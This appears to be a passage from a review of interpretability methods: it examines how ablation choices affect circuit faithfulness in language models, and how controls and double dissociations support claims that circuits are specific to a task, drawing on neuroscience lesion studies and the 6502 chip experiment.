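Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. Ablating connections instead of components raised its score substantially. The version that best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed also kept connections only at the positions the circuit specifies, yet its median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Resampling instead of using means also lowered it, though for connections that difference was not statistically significant.

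The result also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the intact model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On real prompts, a few percentages were in the tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts.

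Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and whose weights came from a known program instead of training. One connection carries information about each character's position, which the program needs but which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit while searching with resampled values, and their methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

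Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits under four replacement methods. At 1,000 connections, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The method also affects how Wang's circuit compares with the best circuits found. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than Wang's, while with the other methods, even circuits smaller than Wang's had losses 84–85% lower.

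Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since a circuit based on such detailed study should score well. That reasoning is partly circular, because the test is supposed to show whether the circuit is good. The search also fits the constants and the circuit together, so some of the performance may come from the constants.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark to compare search methods on the same terms. They define faithfulness as

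*f = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the model − score with everything ablated)*

They measure *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of their summary measures is the average distance between *f* and 1, so a circuit scoring 120% cannot cancel out one scoring 80%. They also train a model to perform IOI with a circuit they chose, so they can check whether a method finds the right connections. In the last column of the table, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

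| Search method | Distance from 1, GPT-2 small | Distance from 1, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Real ablation of each connection, counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

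EAP-IG did best overall across the benchmark's tasks and models. Real ablations did badly on Qwen, possibly because they are so slow that the team used fewer prompts, or because testing connections one at a time doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

Searches that used counterfactual values produced the most faithful circuits, but the benchmark also measures faithfulness with counterfactual values, which favours them. Mean and optimal ablation were slightly better at recovering the known circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections, though this evidence comes from one specially trained model. The optimal constants also came from a simpler procedure than Li and Janson's and were not fitted together with the circuit.

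### When several circuits pass

More than one circuit may pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this non-uniqueness, or strong non-uniqueness if the circuits share few connections. It measures overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number in at least one of them.

Sometimes the different circuits that pass a test differ only trivially. Suppose 90 connections supply 90% of a model's performance, ten more supply 1% each, and the pass mark is 95%. Adding any five of the ten to the 90 reaches the pass mark, so 252 different circuits of 95 connections pass. Any two of them share at least 90 of the at most 100 connections they contain between them, an overlap of 0.9 or more. In the radio, by contrast, the circuits for mains and battery power can both pass even though their power supplies have nothing in common.

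Researchers have found clear cases of more than one circuit explaining the same behavior in small networks, where they can check every possibility. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews an experiment that found several error-free circuits in a single network trained to compute logical functions. It also describes parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that each write the answer when the model reasons step by step.

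*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families on questions that require combining two facts. For each question, it started with a group of neurons that seemed to produce the answer and tested every subset. Alternative subsets that worked were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Because it tested only subsets of the chosen group, it could not find alternatives elsewhere in the model.

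A different circuit may also result from a poor search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 from several kinds of prompt. When tested on plain sentences about two people, the circuit found from those same sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.07, while one found from sentences with added filler scored 0.33. Such differences are weak evidence about whether the model has several mechanisms.

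If the network still performs the task after the proposed circuit is removed, it contains another route. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain the answer to a single prompt, found that the remaining connections scored low. This supports the claim that the circuits were necessary, but it doesn't show that they were sufficient, because a circuit and its remainder can both score low if the task needs parts of each. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the remainder scored 0.1–0.2, about the same as a random circuit, so a score slightly above zero may not be evidence of another route.

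### Testing what each part computes

A circuit can be faithful even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. Keeping the S-inhibition heads intact preserves whatever they do, so the test cannot show whether they signal a position, a name or something else.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the explanation of how the circuit works. The experimenter states what each part computes, then replaces that part's output with the one it produces on a different input that should give the same result. If the explanation is right, the network's behaviour stays the same.

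Wang and colleagues did a simpler test of this kind on the duplicate token and induction heads. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that repeated a different name in the same position. This had less than 8% of the effect on the gap that replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs had. When they changed the position instead, the figure was at least 88%. These heads' outputs therefore carry information about where the repeated name first occurred, and hardly any about which name it is.

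Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, so an experimenter can replace a component's output on one path and leave it alone on another. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or roughly 10¹⁷, paths. Miller and colleagues think the number of paths often makes the method impractical.

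*Causal abstraction* compares the network with a simple algorithm that might describe it. The experimenter matches a variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activity, then makes the same change in both. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding 17 and 25 by carrying a one. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's makes the algorithm output 32 instead of 42. If the matched activity represents the carry, replacing it with the activity from the second sum should make the network answer 32 as well.

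This test is more demanding than an ordinary ablation because the network has to give one particular wrong answer. The score is the percentage of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is B in one question and the third option, labelled M, in another. Inserting the second question's position into the first should produce C, the first question's third label, while inserting its final answer should produce M. In Llama-3.1 8B, they trained a method to find the directions that best matched each variable. For the position variable, the model's answers matched the proposed algorithm's on 74% of swaps on average across layers, and on 84% at the best layer. For the carry variable in addition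 problems, they matched on 54% on average and 65% at the best layer. The model may add numbers in some other way, or the method may have failed to find the carry.

Features from sparse autoencoders did not match the variables better than individual neurons did. For the position variable in Llama, they averaged 55%, compared with 69% for a selection of the layer's ordinary dimensions.

More than one algorithm may pass this test. In the small networks trained on logical functions, exhaustive checks showed that several different algorithms matched the same network under these interventions.

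## Showing that a deficit is specific: controls and double dissociations

A set of parts can be necessary and even sufficient for a task without being specific to it, because the system may use the same parts for everything it does. A drop in performance on one task after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated parts are specific to that task. Experimenters strengthen this evidence with controls, each of which rules out one way that general damage could have caused the deficit.

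Suppose healthy monkeys tell pairs of pictures apart on 95% of trials, while monkeys that have lost area A manage only 60%. The operation also involved anaesthesia, a hole in the skull and some bleeding. In *sham surgery*, the surgeon puts other animals through the same procedure but removes no brain tissue. If the sham group scores 93%, the surgery explains 2 of the 35 lost points. Another group loses the same amount of tissue from a different area. If these monkeys score 88%, losing that much tissue accounts for another 5 points, and only the remaining 28 depend on where the damage is. In drug experiments, an injection of salt solution replaces sham surgery, as it did with Otchy's rats.

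Ablating units in a neural network requires a control for the size of the ablation, though not sham surgery. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the units of language models that seemed most important for grammar, ablated them, and tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. Ablating 0.5% of the units lowered performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random sets of the same size. Ablating 5% lowered it by 15.17%, but random sets of that size lowered it by 12.72%. The part of the damage that depended on the choice of units therefore fell from 4.4 to 2.5 percentage points, even though the total damage was greater.

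The random parts should also be the same kind as the chosen ones. Removing an MLP block usually disturbs a language model far more than removing one attention head, so Li and Subramani matched their random sets to each circuit in both the number and type of components. Even then, the test is fairly easy to pass, because many random parts do little for any task.

### A second task and a second lesion

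If the monkeys without area A can still tell objects apart by touch as well as ever, the result is a *single dissociation*, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. Drowsiness or a lack of motivation is then an unlikely explanation, since either should affect both tasks. But in a 1955 review, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out that the result might only mean that one task is more vulnerable to damage than the other.

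For example, both tasks might draw on the same 100 units of some general resource, with the picture task needing 80 units and the touch task 40. A healthy monkey succeeds at both. A lesion that destroys 30 units leaves 70, so the monkey fails the picture task and passes the touch task, even though the resource it lost is not specific to vision. A lesion that destroys 70 units makes it fail both tasks, but no loss of this resource can make it fail only the touch task.

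Teuber therefore asked for a second lesion with the opposite effect, which he called a *double dissociation*. He added that the two deficits should be comparably severe. In the invented experiment, it might look like this:

| | Telling pictures apart | Telling objects apart by touch |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 95% |
| Area A removed | 60% | 94% |
| Area B removed | 93% | 62% |

A difference in difficulty cannot produce these numbers. If both tasks depended on a single resource, and having more of it never hurt, then the monkeys without area B would have more of it left than those without area A, because they do better with pictures (93% against 60%). They would then do at least as well by touch, but they do worse (62% against 94%).

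The argument depends on comparing the two lesions on the same task, because comparing the two tasks after the same lesion can mislead. If the monkeys without area B had scored 55% with pictures and 50% by touch, each lesion would have impaired a different task more. But these monkeys would have done worse on both tasks than the monkeys with the other lesion, so they might just have had less left of the resource that both tasks need.

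*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for a double dissociation between English and Chinese in 17 language models. It ablated the neurons that seemed most important for one language and measured how much the loss rose on 44 sentences in each. Ablating the Chinese neurons raised the loss more on Chinese than on English in all 17 models. Ablating the English neurons raised it significantly more on English than on Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed a double dissociation.

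A common statistical test, which adds the two differences, gave a more favourable result, with a significantly positive sum in all 17 models. But the sum can be positive even when only one of the two ablations is selective. Suppose ablating the Chinese neurons raises the loss by 1.5 on Chinese and 0.3 on English, while ablating the English neurons raises it by 0.6 on both. The differences are 1.2 and 0, so their sum is 1.2.

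A positive sum is still evidence of some specialisation, even if one language is easier to damage. For example, Chinese may be more fragile in these models, so that any ablation adds an extra 0.4 to its loss. Without that extra loss, the differences would be 0.8 and 0.4, which is a double dissociation with the same sum of 1.2. However, the evidence was less secure because a different measure of a neuron's importance could change which language appeared to have its own neurons.

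### From double dissociation to modules

Neuropsychologists have often taken a double dissociation as evidence for two separate *modules*, each of which does one of the tasks. In 1995 David Plaut tested this inference on a version of the deep dyslexia network that he had built with Shallice. Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words, which name things one can see or touch, better than abstract ones, but neurologists had described a patient who read abstract words better. On a modular account, the brain might have a separate store for each kind of word.

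Plaut's network used the same units for concrete and abstract words, with no separate store for either. All words also passed through the same clean-up loop, which corrected a rough first pattern of meaning. Concrete words differed only in having many more meaning features. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning mostly impaired abstract words, while severe damage to the clean-up loop mostly impaired concrete words.

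The difference in features explains both results. A concrete word has many features that support one another, so the clean-up loop learns to restore it well from a poor initial pattern, and the network comes to rely on the loop for such words. An abstract word has few features, so it depends more on a good initial pattern. Plaut also repeated lesions of the same kind and severity and found that their effects varied widely. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore differ partly by chance, which is a particular problem in a field that relies on single cases.

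One reply is that the network did have two parts with different functions, and that the double dissociation correctly revealed a difference between them, but that it would be a mistake to name the parts after the tasks. Also in 1995, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater examined networks without this division of labour. They argued that such networks show double dissociations only when they are small, because a few units can then strongly affect performance on a few items. In larger networks, damage impaired the same kind of item most, wherever the damage was. If brains are more like the larger networks, a double dissociation between brains is unlikely to be an artefact of small size.

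Max Coltheart and Martin Davies replied to sceptics in 2003 that no result in any science logically proves the theory it supports. On their view, a double dissociation is evidence for modules if modules explain it better than the available alternatives do. This standard is reasonable, but the inference is then only as strong as the search for alternatives. Plaut had already supplied an alternative explanation for the double dissociation between concrete and abstract words.

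### Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the 6502, traced its wiring and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

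| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

Some transistors stopped only one game when removed. An experimenter who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, and could even cite a double dissociation as evidence.

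Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor matters only when an addition carries a 1 into the last column, and only *Donkey Kong* among the three games adds numbers that large while starting. Removing the transistor would then stop only *Donkey Kong*. But a fourth game that adds large numbers would fail too, and a version of *Donkey Kong* that avoided them would still run. The chip cannot contain a part for the game, because the game is a program stored outside the chip.

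Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor and tested the processor on whole games, which each combine many operations. They suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, but add that neuroscientists can rarely design a task that engages only one kind of computation.

One objection is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier, more redundant and more robust, and that after damage one region can take over from another. Brains are also more strongly divided into specialised areas. The visual cortex, for example, does not become an auditory cortex when an animal starts listening. A processor is designed to run any program on the same hardware, so it is an unusually bad place to look for parts devoted to one task.

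However, some of these differences make the chip a better test case. Its transistors are all of one type, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can remove exactly one part without affecting the others. The experiment proves that inferring dedicated parts from selective failures can be wrong even under ideal conditions. It doesn't show how often the inference is wrong in brains or trained networks, where the parts may really have specialised.

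### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a *localizer*. They scan the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and mark the places that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave language models a similar test, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They treated each number in the residual stream after every layer as a unit, and selected the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 131,072 of these units, so 1% is about 1,300.

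The intact models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B repeated "fool" when its language units were removed, but still gave the right ending when random units were removed instead. Across ten models and three sets of language tasks, ablating language units that made up only 0.125% of each model's units reduced performance with a large effect size of 0.8 (the change in score divided by the spread of scores), compared with 0.1 for random units.

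This is good evidence that the models depend on the selected units, but it does not show a dissociation between language and other abilities, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out. A patient with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. A language model receives every problem as text, so a model that can no longer process sentences fails every task, including those meant to test other abilities.

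Units chosen for reasoning or social understanding gave less consistent results. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two more localizers, one comparing hard with easy arithmetic and one comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for reasoning, and only four showed it for social understanding.

Some of the same researchers used stricter controls in a follow-up study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. They compared ablating the selected units with ablating random units and those that the localizer had activated least. Ablating the least active units sometimes did more damage than ablating the selected ones. Ablating units selected for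 mathematics often impaired social reasoning more than ablating units selected for social reasoning. A unit can evidently respond strongly to a kind of problem without doing much to solve it, as Morcos and colleagues had found for class-selective units in image networks.

### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani compared each circuit with the circuits for other tasks and with random sets. They used five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, indirect object identification (IOI), answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones.

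For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then set the circuit's components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples (using means instead of zeros led to the same conclusions). They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and blocks, and with two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which passes importance backwards from layer to layer by different rules.

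Their measure of specificity is

*specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated − average accuracy lost on that task when the other tasks' circuits are ablated*

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 59, the gap is 1 point. The study also measured consistency, the share of a single example's components that belong to the task's circuit.

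| Parts | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, ablating the component-level circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating the circuit for an unrelated task impaired addition almost as much as ablating the addition circuit did. An experimenter who had used only the random control might have concluded that the circuit was specific to addition.

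The circuits shared many components. With EAP-IG, any two tasks' circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task, so these look like general-purpose parts.

A small gap could also arise if both ablations reduced accuracy to zero, leaving no room for a difference. Li and Subramani's other tests make this less likely to explain the whole result. They kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit, divided each pair of these smaller circuits into shared and unshared components, and ablated the groups separately. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components did the most harm, and removing the components found only in that task's circuit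 harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was the exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron-level circuits were specific, except the IOI circuit, which could be ablated without affecting IOI. But only about 4% of the neurons important to a typical example were in the task's circuit. On Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

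The circuits also depended on the method of estimating importance. For the same task, the component-level circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

### What could reconcile the results

Other experiments have found much clearer specialisation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons most important for each task, then ablated them while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

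Language showed the clearest double dissociation. Ablating language neurons reduced performance by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by under 0.5 points on tasks in the other domains, and ablating the other domains' neurons reduced language performance by under 0.4 points. Ablating social neurons had weaker effects (7.9 points against 2.0), and the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant.

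The result for language seems to contradict that of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units. One reason is that the two teams looked for different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that were more active for sentences than for non-words, which a model may need to process any text. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that pushed the model toward one answer over another, such as "is" over "are".

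Han and colleagues also changed activity less drastically. When the model solved 86 + 15, they gave the chosen neurons the values those neurons would have had on 86 + 16. Both problems have the same grammar, so any neuron that processes grammar keeps nearly the same value. The tiny effect of the language neurons on arithmetic therefore shows that they don't carry the numbers, but it doesn't show that the model could add without them. AlKhamissi and colleagues switched their units off, which risks unrelated damage. But the replacement value cannot fully explain the results, because Han and colleagues repeated their experiment in one model with zeros and with means, and damage was still greater within a domain than across domains.

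The size of the ablation might explain part of the disagreement with Li and Subramani's component-level results. A single MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so a circuit with many whole blocks is a very large lesion. Han and colleagues varied the size in one of their models, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons ablated | Points lost, same domain | Points lost, other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
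| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

Larger ablations are much less specific when measured by the ratio, but more specific when measured by the difference, which is the measure Li and Subramani use. Size alone is therefore unlikely to have reduced the component-level gap to 0.7 points. More likely, heads and blocks each do several jobs, so removing one to impair addition also impairs its other functions. Neurons and sparse autoencoder features are small enough to separate some of these jobs. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated two features chosen for a language, and the loss rose far more on text in that language than on text in others.

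The choice of tasks matters too. Li and Subramani's tasks mostly come from different domains, and their neuron-level circuits were nearly separate, except that the circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped. Han and colleagues similarly found an average overlap of 3.0% between domains and 12.9% within them, so even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Some of the overlap within a domain may come from the wording, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template. But GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that shared vocabulary is not enough to produce the separation.

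Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for five tasks of linguistic form, such as grammar, with circuits for five tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. Two measures of similarity gave different results. Circuits for two grammatical tasks overlapped little more than circuits for a grammatical task and a reasoning task, so there was no single language network. However, a circuit for one task of form could perform another such task better than it could perform a reasoning task, so different connections may do similar work.

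A system can also contain both general and specialised parts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that ablating a shared core of about 1% of a model's parameters disrupted every language, while ablating parameters selected for one language caused milder and more selective damage. Two studies of the same model may therefore reach different but correct conclusions, because searching for the parts that matter most tends to reveal the core, while searching for parts that matter more for one task than for another tends to reveal the specialised parts.

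### Judging a claim of specificity

1. Did ablating other parts of the same number and type do clearly less damage, over several random draws?
2. Did the experimenters also ablate parts that matter for other tasks?
3. Did performance on a second task survive, and was that task hard enough to reveal a deficit?
4. Did another ablation have the opposite effect, with each half of the double dissociation significant by itself?
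5. Were all the scores far enough from chance and from perfect to show a difference?
6. Does the result hold for a different replacement value, a different size of ablation and a different way of choosing the parts?
7. Did the experimenters choose the parts on one set of examples and test them on another?
8. Is the claim that damage affects this task most, or that the part exists to do this task? A Donkey Kong transistor meets only the first description.
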